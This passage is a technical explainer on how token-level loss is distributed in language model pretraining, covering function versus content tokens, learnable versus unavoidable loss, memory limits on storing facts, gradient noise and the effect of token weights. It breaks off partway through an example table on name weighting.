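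The average loss can improve while predictions of many rare words get worse. Pythia-7B had a lower perplexity than the smaller Pythia-1B in every domain of Paloma, yet the smaller model was better on 8.5% to 32.1% of vocabulary items, depending on the source. Most of these items were rare. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since a rare item occurs only a few times in a test text, but the smaller model also did better on about 10% of frequent items.

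### Content tokens hold about three quarters

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, conclude that predicting content tokens after function tokens dominates pretraining. They defined function tokens as the most frequent tokens that together make up 40% of all occurrences in a sample of SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. This gave 122 function tokens, and all others counted as content tokens. They trained two models on the whole corpus, one with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers and one with 1.5 billion parameters and 2 layers, and sorted every prediction by whether the current and next tokens were function or content tokens.

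They do not report each group's share of the total loss, but we can estimate it by assuming that a token's class does not depend on the class of the token before it. The last two columns below use this assumption.

| Current token → next token | Average loss, 1.5B model | Average loss, 8B model | Estimated token share | Estimated loss share, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 24% | 36% |
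| content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 36% | 39% |
| function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 16% | 11% |
| content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 24% | 14% |

The real shares may differ, because some pairs, such as "of the", are very common. But apart from the ends of documents, the text must switch from function to content tokens as often as it switches back, so the size of one group fixes the sizes of the other three. Whatever that size is, function tokens account for between 22% and 29% of the 8B model's loss, and content tokens account for 71% to 78%.

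The word "dominates" is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues base it on content tokens after function tokens having the highest average loss, but a group's share of the total loss also depends on how many tokens it contains. Content tokens after function tokens account for more of the loss than content tokens after other content tokens only if they make up more than about 25% of all tokens. The estimate of 24% is too close to that threshold to show which group accounts for more.

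Zhang's team also observes that the larger model mainly improves on content tokens. Its average loss was 0.61 nats lower than the smaller model's in both groups of content tokens, compared with about 0.25 nats lower for function tokens. In percentage terms, however, the loss fell by similar amounts in all four groups, between 12% and 17%, so content tokens accounted for almost the same share of the loss in both models.

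### Why the two results are compatible

The Paloma result suggests that common tokens account for much of the loss, while Zhang's team emphasises content tokens. These can both be true. Both studies sort tokens by frequency, which Zhang's team uses as a substitute for grammatical role, and they differ mainly in the cutoff. Paloma's frequent group has about 2,500 items, some twenty times as many as the 122 function tokens in Zhang's study.

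If the figures carried over from one study to the other, the top 122 tokens would account for about a quarter of the loss and the next 2,400 or so for another quarter. The second group must contain many ordinary content words and word pieces, because English has only a few hundred function words. The studies used different models, tokenizers and texts, so this division is approximate.

Even the list of 122 contains more than grammar. It includes "people", "time", "new", "said" and the ending "ing". It also includes all ten digits and the pieces "200" and "201", which begin the years from 2000 to 2019. These number tokens make up 1.9% of the corpus. Many of them presumably belong to dates, prices and measurements, so some of the loss that Zhang's team assigns to function tokens falls on facts.

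The group of tokens with the highest average loss includes facts, such as the place of birth after "born in", but also tokens that aren't facts, such as the noun after "she picked up the".

### Whether function words dominate the loss

An untrained model gives every item in its vocabulary about the same probability, so the loss on every prediction is about the same (about 11.8 nats with the 128,000 items in Zhang's tokenizer). Each kind of token's share of the loss therefore starts out equal to its share of the tokens, which is 40% for the 122 function tokens. The losses on "the", "of" and the comma fell rapidly during the first 3,000 steps, about 2% of the training run. By the end, function tokens accounted for only 22% to 29% of the loss.

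Function words are very common, but they do not make up most of the tokens or most of the loss in these models. A broader definition that included rarer grammatical words would raise both shares somewhat. Even so, content tokens account for about three times as much of the loss as function tokens in the trained model, which contradicts the idea that grammar takes up most of the loss. Facts may still receive too little of the training signal, because most content words are not facts.

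Any report of a loss share needs to state the stage of training at which it was measured. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked individual tokens in test text through more than 100 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed high at first, then fell sharply and levelled off. This drop came early for many tokens, and progressively fewer tokens had it later. A kind of token can therefore make up a growing share of the loss even while the model is getting better at predicting it, because the loss on other kinds falls faster. Measuring the shares at several points in training makes this visible. Wang and colleagues group tokens by when the model learns them, which does not distinguish rare facts from words that are hard to predict for other reasons.

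Shares measured in pretraining also may not apply to fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1. The share of tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats rose from about 55% before this training to about 75% after it. That 75% can add at most 0.075 nats to the average loss, so most of the remaining signal comes from a minority of difficult tokens.

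These recent breakdowns sort tokens by frequency, neighbouring token, learning time or size of loss, and none isolates the tokens that carry facts. Measuring the loss on those tokens would take little compute, since one modern graphics processor can compute the losses of an open 7-billion-parameter model on a million tokens in a few minutes. Most of the work would be labelling the tokens and checking the labels.

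## Separating the loss that training can remove from the loss it cannot

Some kinds of token, such as the first word of a document, can account for much of the loss even though training can remove little of it. To test whether equal weights give facts too little training signal, researchers need to know how much of the loss on factual tokens training can remove.

### Entropy and divergence

Take one position in a text. Let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. Over many texts with the same beginning, the average loss at that position is −Σ p(y) ln q(y), where Σ means a sum over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits this into two parts:

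average loss = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

The sum before the plus sign is the entropy of the text at that position. It does not contain q, so no model can change it. The sum after the plus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, average each part over all contexts to get the unavoidable and the learnable loss of a whole corpus.

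Suppose writers continue "Marie Curie was born in" in only three ways. With invented probabilities, the two parts are:

| Next token | True probability | Model's probability | Entropy (nats) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Poland | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 1867 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| anything else | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.86 |

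The average loss is 1.89 nats, of which training could remove 0.86. To apply the split to a kind of token, we add up the rows for that kind over all positions in the text. The total divergence is never negative, but the learnable loss for one kind is negative when the model predicts that kind too often. Here the model gives "Poland" too high a probability, so correcting its probabilities would raise the loss on that token and lower it on the other two.

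Some of the learnable loss on a factual token can come from misjudging how often writers state that kind of fact, rather than from not knowing the fact. Suppose writers give a year at some point in a text 30% of the time, and the year is always 1867. The model gives years a total probability of 0.1, including 0.06 for 1867. When "1867" comes next, the learnable loss is ln (0.3 ÷ 0.06), or 1.61 nats. Of this, ln (0.3 ÷ 0.1), or 1.10 nats, comes from underestimating how often writers give a year there. The other 0.51 nats come from doubt about which year it was.

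Learning both facts in the full sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." can remove at most 3.9 of the 16.3 nats, 1.6 on "Warsaw" and 2.3 on "1867". Removing all 3.9 would require the model to be certain of both tokens. The predictor with access to Curie's biography removed 3.1 nats because it still gave some probability to other continuations. Training cannot remove most of the loss on "Marie". If one document in 800 began with that name, a perfect predictor would still have a loss of 6.7 nats there, compared with the model's 6.9.

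### Estimating the learnable part

Nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text, and a model's own probabilities can't be used to work out how much of its loss training could remove. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency. This model is perfectly calibrated, because tokens it gives a 5% probability occur 5% of the time, but it still has nearly everything in the text left to learn.

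Researchers can calculate the entropy of artificial text exactly. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) uses text from a Markov source, a program that picks each token at random with probabilities that depend on the tokens just before it. The study divides the loss above the entropy into approximation (what the model cannot represent), estimation (what it could not learn from limited data) and memorisation. For a source with an entropy of 1.65 nats, these were 0.04, 0.10 and 2.29 nats. Almost all the removable loss therefore came from memorising repeated data, which shows that loss above the entropy can have little to do with missing knowledge. For a second source, replacing some training tokens with random ones reduced the memorisation term from 4.78 to 2.02 nats.

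One way to estimate the unavoidable loss on real text is to measure the loss of models of increasing size and extrapolate to an infinitely large one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted such curves to web pages from August 2026 and estimated an unavoidable loss of 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.27 nats per token. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token would then have about 0.73 nats of learnable loss, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 0.96.

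The extrapolation also depends on what the researchers vary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, point out that if researchers increase only the model's size, the estimate of unavoidable loss includes loss caused by limited training data. Facts that appear too rarely in the data would then look unlearnable. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* adds that very large models improve more slowly than the usual curve predicts, which makes any extrapolated floor less certain. A single floor for the whole corpus also does not separate the unavoidable loss on names from that on commas, so researchers would have to fit a separate curve to each kind of token.

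A larger model can stand in for the true probabilities at each position. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran small and large versions of the open model LLaMA on Wikipedia articles created after both had finished training. Where the small model was uncertain and the large one was nearly sure, they attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge. In their examples these tokens tended to be dates, people and technical terms, which supports the idea that much of the learnable loss falls on facts, but they did not measure these tokens' share of that loss. A simple classifier given the small model's internal activations could predict whether the large model would be sure, with a score above 0.9 where 0.5 is chance, though the test left out the intermediate cases.

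The large model has not learned every fact either, so this method counts some missing knowledge as unavoidable, especially for obscure people. If the large model has memorised the text, the method makes the opposite error and counts a free choice of words as something to learn. For example, a writer might follow "Marie Curie was" with "born", "a" or "the", but a model that has memorised the page gives "born" a very high probability. The method also judges models by their confidence, so it can overlook a small model's confident errors.

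A more direct method compares the model with one that has seen the fact. The second model can be a copy with extra training on the fact, or the same model with the fact in its context. Lazaridou's comparison of news models with older and newer training data used the same approach. If the added text has the same wording as the test text, the second model also learns the wording, and the estimate of how much loss the fact removes is too high. Stating the fact in a different form, such as a table entry ("Curie, birthplace: Warsaw"), reduces this bias. Some bias remains because any mention of Warsaw makes the model more likely to write "Warsaw" where it might have written "Poland".

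Ahdritz and colleagues also use the context in another way that needs no second model or outside source. They have the small model generate several candidate next tokens, add each one to the prompt as if it were the answer, and have the model predict the next token again. They expected the model to copy the proposed answer when it lacked a fact, and to stay uncertain when the choice of words was open. This method did better than chance but was less accurate than the classifier.

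Researchers can also find learnable loss by averaging the predictions of several models of the same size. The averaged predictions usually have a lower loss than the models do on average, and the difference must have been learnable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stress that this method misses every error the models share. It would barely detect the loss on an obscure birthplace that none of the models has learned, so it is weakest for rare facts.

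Training methods that choose their own token weights usually rely on excess loss, the training model's loss on a token minus a reference model's loss on the same token. The entropy is the same for both models and cancels, which leaves

average excess loss = divergence of the training model − divergence of the reference model

The estimate is therefore too low by the reference model's own learnable loss. Suppose a perfect predictor would give "1867" a probability of 0.9, the reference model gives it 0.3 and the training model 0.1. The training model's learnable loss is 2.2 nats, but its excess loss is only 1.1. If the reference model also gives 0.1, the excess loss is zero, the same as for an unpredictable token. Excess loss is negative if the training model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does.

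All these estimates are more reliable as averages over thousands of tokens than for a single token. *Know Your Limits* (2025) compared entropy estimates for individual tokens with an ordinary language model's losses on them, and the estimates accounted for only a third of the variation in those losses (R² = 0.33). Some scatter is inevitable because entropy is an average over all the tokens that could have come next, while the loss depends on the one that did. A careful study would report the learnable loss on names and dates with at least two reference models, since the gap between the results shows how much they depend on the choice of model.

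### Frequent facts come first

Pan and colleagues offer a theory of which facts a model fails to learn. They treat text as the product of two processes, one that picks a fact and a grammar that puts it into words. The grammar has a fixed number of parameters however much text there is, but the number of facts is unlimited. Each new sentence either reuses a fact, with a probability roughly proportional to how often it has already appeared, or introduces a new one. As a result, a few facts appear very often and many others appear rarely.

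Suppose a model learns from N sentences in the best possible way. Pan and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, its learnable loss per sentence is at most of the order of

(a constant for knowledge) ÷ N^(1−α) + (a constant for syntax) ÷ N

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the tail of rare facts is heavier. The experiments with real web text imply that α is roughly 0.7. At that value, ten times as much text would divide the syntax term by ten but the knowledge term only by about two. The model therefore learns grammar early and learns increasingly rare facts for the rest of training.

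A second theorem leaves out syntax and considers a model that can store only C bits about the facts, though its builder knows them all. Each additional bit used on a fact cuts the remaining loss on that fact by a constant factor. The best allocation puts each bit where it lowers the average loss most, which depends on how often the fact comes up. If every bit halves the remaining loss, a fact that is eight times as frequent as another gets three more bits. Facts below a certain frequency get no bits, because even the first bit would lower the average loss more if used on another fact. A larger memory lowers this cutoff.

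Token weights would multiply the frequencies in this calculation, so a fact with ten times the weight would get as much memory as one that is ten times as common. But giving every name and date the same extra weight would change nothing here, because the facts share memory only with one another and their order would stay the same. Extra weight helps a rare fact only if it exceeds the weight on common facts, or if it frees memory that the model would otherwise use for grammar and style. The theorem does not cover the second case.

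To test the theory, Pan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. As the models grew, the loss fell first on the people who appeared most often and later on the rarer ones. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many times it went through the training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, report that the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, reached roughly 40% accuracy on people who appeared only four times. When every person appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat until the models reached a critical size and then dropped sharply.

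Pan and colleagues also trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tested them on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. The smaller models could not answer questions about rare facts, and larger models could answer questions about rarer ones. This fits the theory, but the researchers used each answer's popularity as a proxy for its frequency in the training text. The theorem also describes the best possible use of memory, which real training may not achieve. None of these experiments changed the token weights, so they show which facts a small model misses under equal weights but not whether it would have learned those facts under other weights.

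### False statements as a result of limited memory

Limited memory explains why a model does not know a fact, but not why it states something false instead of expressing doubt. Guo and Li address this with a theorem about judging whether statements are true. They consider a huge set of plausible statements, of which a tiny, random fraction are facts, so no pattern distinguishes the facts from the rest. A model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1, and its error is the logarithmic loss. They ask how the model should use a limited memory if the training data contain no mistakes and every statement outside the list of facts counts as false.

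The best solution gives all facts the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, but a fraction f of them get exactly the same high confidence as the facts. The memory this requires is

bits per fact = log₂ (1 ÷ f)

With 3 bits per fact, the model accepts one false statement in 8, and with 10 bits, one in 1,024. Even then, the accepted falsehoods can far outnumber the facts. A confidence threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects these errors also rejects every fact. The model could accept fewer falsehoods by forgetting some facts, but to accept none, it would need unlimited memory or have to reject every statement.

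Guo and Li tested this on small transformers (the standard design of language models), which they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. They needed about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When Guo and Li adapted Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model, to recognise 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers, the excess was 14% to 22%. Earlier training on ordinary text made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

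In this account, token weights could reduce false statements only if they gave facts more memory. Guo and Li argue that random facts compete with grammar and other regularities for the same limited capacity, which usually goes to the regularities because learning them lowers the loss more. Heavier weights on names and dates might shift some of that capacity to facts. If they doubled the memory from 5 to 10 bits per fact, the fraction of false statements accepted would fall from 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,024. Guo and Li did not test this, and the heavier weights would worsen predictions of everything else.

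Guo and Li varied the weight of true strings relative to false ones. With more weight on the true strings, the networks recognised them better but also accepted many more false ones, and they stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore recommend more emphasis on rejecting falsehoods. This result does not carry over directly to ordinary language models, which train on text without true or false labels. Their probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of "1867" automatically lowers that of "1868" in the same place. Guo and Li's networks judged each string separately, without this constraint.

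### Training on every token and on answers alone

A simple way to find out whether the other tokens interfere with facts is to remove them from the loss. Zhang and Chen did so in their artificial world of people, relations and two-step questions, where they could calculate every part of the loss. They split the loss into three terms:

loss = entropy of the training set + residual + the model's difference from a reference predictor

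The reference predictor has all the facts needed for the questions but treats every person alike. After "Ann's mother's", it gives each of the mother's ten relations the same probability. In the training set, only about two of the ten follow any given description. If those two are equally frequent, a model that memorises them has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, there, while the reference predictor has a loss of 2.30. The difference of 1.61 nats is part of the residual. Memorising which relations appear lowers the training loss but adds no facts about Ann's family to the model.

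Averaged over all predicted tokens, the entropy of the training set was 0.52 nats and the residual was 0.17. A model that knew every fact but had memorised no chance features of the sample would therefore still have a training loss of 0.69 nats, none of it on the answers. In training text, some of the loss that looks learnable can be removed only by memorising which sentences the corpus happens to contain, so held-out text gives a better estimate of the learnable loss.

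Zhang and Chen then trained the design that had done best with ordinary training in several ways. The table shows its average accuracy over six runs on the two-step questions:

| What the model had to predict | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| every token, as it occurred | 78% | 49% |
| every token, with training-set frequencies as targets | 93% | 73% |
| every token, with the reference predictor's probabilities as targets | 93% | 58% |
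| the same, without the relation after "Ann's mother's" | 100% | 99% |
| only the answer of each sentence | 99% | 99% |

Training on answers alone gives all other tokens a weight of zero, and it was clearly better here. Most of the harm came from a single target, the relation after "Ann's mother's". But training on other non-answer tokens could also help. When Zhang and Chen kept the reference probabilities and removed the non-answer targets from the one-step sentences, such as "Ann's mother is Beth", final accuracy fell from 58% to 41%. With ordinary targets, removing only the harmful relation raised accuracy from 49% to 61%, still far below 99%.

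Throughout the decline, the models answered every one-step question correctly, so equal weights did not make them forget any facts. They lost the ability to combine two facts. All 10,000 facts were stated in one sentence pattern, and the models had ample capacity to store them. Three designs that were more conventional almost never answered the two-step questions under either kind of training. The study is therefore good evidence that targets on some non-factual tokens can interfere with a model's use of knowledge, but it does not support the claim that they prevent a model from storing it.

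### Whether equal weights correct themselves

Defenders of equal weights can reply that the loss already focuses training on what the model has not yet learned. Once a model predicts "of" almost perfectly, both the loss on that token and its gradient with respect to the model's output scores are close to zero, so the training signal comes mostly from harder tokens.

The average loss may fall smoothly because different tokens are learned at different times. Wang and colleagues considered this explanation alongside two others, the general dynamics of training and a smooth fall on every token. The sudden drops they saw on individual tokens support the first explanation. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the loss at first fell for facts of every frequency, as the models learned the sentence patterns, and later fell for common facts before rare ones.

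The argument works best for text with one correct continuation. Real text also contains open choices of words. Take 100 tokens, of which 60 are predictable grammar, 30 are open choices and 10 are facts. The invented figures below show the total loss on each kind in nats:

| Stage of training | Grammar | Open choices | Facts | Facts' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 708 | 354 | 118 | 10% |
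| Grammar learned | 3 | 75 | 40 | 34% |
| Facts learned | 3 | 75 | 5 | 6% |

After the model has learned the grammar, facts account for only a third of the loss but nearly all of the loss that training can still remove, so the argument holds for learnable loss. But training cannot remove the 75 nats of loss on open choices, which keep adding noise to training, so the tokens with the highest loss are not necessarily the ones worth learning.

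Rare facts are a more serious problem for the argument, because a high loss on each occurrence does not make up for a low frequency. Suppose a fact appears once in a billion tokens and the model could save 5 nats each time. Learning it would lower the average loss by 5 billionths of a nat. If one token in 20 is a comma, lowering the loss on each comma by 0.001 nats would lower the average by 50 millionths of a nat, ten thousand times as much. A model with memory to spare can do both, but one without it lowers the average loss more by improving its comma predictions, even though they are already good. In Chung and Kim's experiments, a larger vocabulary had a similar effect, lowering the average loss but raising the loss on rare words.

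It is uncertain how often a large model runs out of room for facts. Guo and Li's small networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter, in line with earlier work on memorising random data. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for more than 400 million facts of 30 bits each if it stored nothing else. That is plenty for the birthplaces of famous scientists but not for every name, date and price on the web, and much of the capacity goes to language itself. A model of any size can also miss a fact because it appeared too few times in the training data.

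To tell these cases apart, researchers can group facts by how often they appear in the training data and track each group's learnable loss during training. If the loss on rare facts is still falling when training ends, more training on the same data would probably help. If it has levelled off and a larger model trained on the same data does better, the limit is probably the smaller model's capacity, and extra weight on those facts would have to take capacity from something else. If even the larger model does no better, the facts may appear too rarely in the data for either model to learn them.

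## What a token weight does to the gradient and to the learned probabilities

The formula for the gradient explains why the tokens' shares of the gradient in the Curie sentence differed from their shares of the loss. The gradient also determines which probabilities the model learns, and some kinds of token weight change those probabilities in ways that make false statements more frequent.

### Derivation of the gradient

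As before, q(v) is the model's probability for token v, and p(v) is the true one. If z(v) is the token's score, the softmax function sets q(v) = exp z(v) ÷ Σ exp z(u), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If token y comes next, the loss is

−ln q(y) = −z(y) + ln Σ exp z(u)

The gradient of the loss with respect to one score, z(v), has two parts. The term −z(y) contributes −1 if v is the token that came next and 0 if it is not. The logarithm contributes exp z(v) ÷ Σ exp z(u), which is q(v). The gradient is therefore q(v) − 1 for the observed token and q(v) for every other token.

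In the earlier example, the model assigned the tokens after "Marie Curie was born in" a probability of 0.2 for "Warsaw", 0.3 for "Poland", 0.06 for "1867" and 0.44 for anything else. If the text continues with "Warsaw", the slopes are −0.8, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.44. A training step moves against the slope, so it raises the score of "Warsaw" and lowers the others. The score of "Poland" falls the most of the tokens named here, although "Poland" would also have made the sentence true.

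The absolute values of the slopes add up to 2 × (1 − q(y)), as *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to prefer some answers over others, also derives. This total is twice the push on the observed token's own score, so it can't exceed 2:

| Probability of the observed token | Loss (nats) | Total push on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
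| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.00 |

Between the last two rows the loss triples, but the push grows by only 11%. The invented text from the previous section, with its 60 grammar tokens, 30 open choices and 10 facts, shows what this does to the shares. If all tokens of a kind have the same loss, the facts' shares are:

| Stage of training | Facts' share of the loss | Facts' share of the push |
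|---|---|---|
| Grammar learned | 34% | 24% |
| Facts learned | 6% | 11% |

The loss share thus overstates the influence of badly predicted facts and understates the influence of facts that the model has partly learned. Open choices account for most of the gradient at both stages, 68% at the first and 80% at the second.

These are shares of the gradient for the scores, not for the parameters. *ProFit*, a 2026 paper on selecting tokens for fine-tuning, gives the parameter gradient as the score gradient multiplied by a matrix of how strongly each score responds to each parameter. That matrix differs from position to position. Like these shares, the analysis in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only the scores. The paper studied distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and found that a tenth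 of the tokens supplied about three quarters of the total push. In its loss, the push also grows with the disagreement between the two models, so the figure does not apply to ordinary training.

### Noise from open choices

Over many texts with the same beginning, token v comes next a fraction p(v) of the time, so the average slope for its score is q(v) − p(v). This average is zero for a model that has learned the true probabilities, but the single steps are not. After "Marie Curie was born in", such a model still receives these pushes:

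| Next token | How often | Push on "Warsaw" | Push on "Poland" | Push on "1867" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 50% | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Poland | 20% | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| 1867 | 30% | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared lengths of independent random pushes add up, so the squared length of the gradient is the natural measure of this noise. For a perfect predictor it averages 1 − Σ p(v)², which is 0.62 in the table, 0.9 where ten continuations are equally likely, and 0 where only one is possible. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) makes a similar calculation for fine-tuning. The squared length is close to 1 where the model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, and about 0.0002 where it gives the observed token 99%. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) objects to uniform weighting in reinforcement learning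 for the same reason, that one sampled token poorly represents a choice among several plausible ones.

A simplified derivation quantifies the suspicion of Hu and colleagues that noisy tokens drown out the facts. Suppose a stretch of training text contains n mentions of a fact that the model has not learned, each with a push of length 1 in the same direction, and N open choices, each with a random push of average squared length s. The pushes from the mentions add up to length n, while the random pushes partly cancel and add up to a length of about √(sN). If the fact appears once in ten million tokens, of which three million are open choices with s = 0.9, the noise is about 1,600 times as large as the signal.

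The total noise is much larger than the fact's gradient, but most of it moves the parameters in directions unrelated to the fact. If the noise were spread evenly over D independent directions, only √(sN ÷ D) would fall along the direction that matters for the fact. That is 1.6 for a million directions and 0.16 for a hundred million. Real gradients are not spread evenly, so the formula can't determine whether noise overwhelms facts. It does show that the quantity to measure is the noise along the fact's own gradient, not the total noise.

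### Batch size, repeated exposure and adaptive optimisers

A batch four times as large halves the noise in the average gradient, but the same amount of text then yields a quarter as many steps. If the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) also rises fourfold, the updates from the whole text add up to roughly the same signal and noise as before. Larger batches therefore make each step less noisy without giving a rare fact more influence on training.

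Repeated exposure helps against noise. Doubling the text doubles the signal but increases the noise by a factor of only 1.4, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the amount of text. If the noise comes from other tokens, a weight of 4 on the fact improves the ratio as much as sixteen times the text would. If noise were the only obstacle, equal weights would delay the learning of facts but not prevent it.

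Limited model capacity is harder to overcome. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with educational web pages. When the biographies made up a fifth of the text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share passed 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%.

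Noise is an unlikely explanation for failure after 3,000 exposures. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to the competition for limited capacity described earlier, in which a small model's capacity goes to the web text. Deleting some of the biographies at random helped because the remaining ones then appeared more often. Adding shorter versions of the same facts also helped. A larger weight on the facts should work in the same way, by increasing how much learning them reduces the loss, though the study did not test weights.

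The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects rare tokens. Under plain gradient descent every parameter has the same learning rate, and the slope that a token contributes to the average loss is proportional to its frequency. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a separate parameter for each token. After t steps, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

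(1 − learning rate × frequency)^t

If one token makes up 10% of the text and another makes up 0.001%, a learning rate of 10 removes the error on the common token in one step but takes about 6,900 steps to halve the error on the rare one. A much higher rate would make the common token's parameter overshoot by more at every step.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels the effect of token frequency on step size. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them. The same gap appeared in smaller models and image classifiers even when every step used the entire dataset, so sampling noise did not cause it. Giving rare tokens more weight improved plain gradient descent,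 which suggests that Adam already has part of the effect such weights are meant to have.

A fact can be rare, however, even when its tokens are common. "Warsaw" may appear often in a corpus that mentions Curie's birthplace only once. Adam can rescale the parameters that belong to a token, but in parameters that many facts share, it can't separate the gradient of one fact from the noise because it divides both by the same number.

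Few studies have measured noise in pretraining directly. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the gradient noise scale, which compares the variation among gradients with their average size. For smaller models, the noise scale was lower when texts were ordered by linguistic difficulty than when they were ordered randomly. With random order, the loss improved at first but worsened late in a run of 300 billion tokens. This fits the idea that noise can do harm, but the measure covers whole gradients, so it does not show which tokens the noise comes from.

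### Weights that depend only on the preceding text

Some weights are fixed before the next token is known. A rule might, for example, give weight 4 to whatever follows "was born in". The derivation of its effect is short. At that position the average weighted loss is

4 × [−Σ p(v) ln q(v)]

Multiplying a function by 4 does not move its lowest point, so the loss is still lowest when q(v) = p(v). A model that can represent the true probabilities at every position, and trains long enough to find them, learns the same probabilities under any positive weights of this sort.

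The weights matter when the model can't fit each context separately. A small model might, for example, be unable to distinguish Marie Curie from her husband Pierre, who was born in Paris. If "Curie was born in" continues with "Warsaw" 80% of the time in texts about Marie and never in texts about Pierre, and both kinds of text are equally common, the best single probability for "Warsaw" is 40%. A weight of 4 on the texts about Marie raises it to 4 × 0.8 ÷ (4 + 1), or 64%. The model then predicts Marie's birthplace better but places Pierre's birth in Warsaw more often.

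In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for models used on a different mix of inputs from the one they trained on. If the model family contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs, then with enough data no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor. If it does not, weighting can be better. They argue that large modern models come close to containing the true relationship, but this is doubtful for rare facts, given how much capacity they seem to need. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is generally not true for neural networks.

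### Weights that depend on the token itself

A named-entity recogniser labels the token that actually came next, so a weight based on its labels depends on the outcome. This changes the best solution. In the derivation, the average loss at one position is now

−Σ w(v) p(v) ln q(v)

Let Z be the sum of w(v) p(v) over the vocabulary, and let p*(v) = w(v) p(v) ÷ Z. The p*(v) sum to one, and the loss equals Z × [−Σ p*(v) ln q(v)]. The term in brackets is the ordinary average loss for text with probabilities p*, and Z does not depend on q, so the loss is lowest when q(v) = p*(v), which means the model learns each token's probability multiplied by its weight and renormalised.

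*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) discusses the same formula for economic forecasts. If people judge forecasters only when a disaster has happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. In one simulation, the paper compares the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately far too high. The best forecast had an average logarithmic loss of 1.22 over all cases, compared with 5.90 for the exaggerated one. But when only the highest 5% of outcomes were counted, the exaggerated forecast had the lower loss, 1.88 compared with 2.30.

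For a language model, take the words "The bridge was designed by". Suppose the model knows so little about the bridge that the best it can do is match what follows in similar sentences. A name follows 40% of the time, and names have a weight of 4. The individual percentages are invented:

| Next token | True probability | Weight × probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telford | 24% | 0.96 | 44% |
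| Brunel | 12% | 0.48 | 22% |
| another name | 4% | 0.16 | 7% |
| a (as in "a local firm") | 36% | 0.36 | 16% |
| the (as in "the city's engineers") | 24% | 0.24 | 11% |

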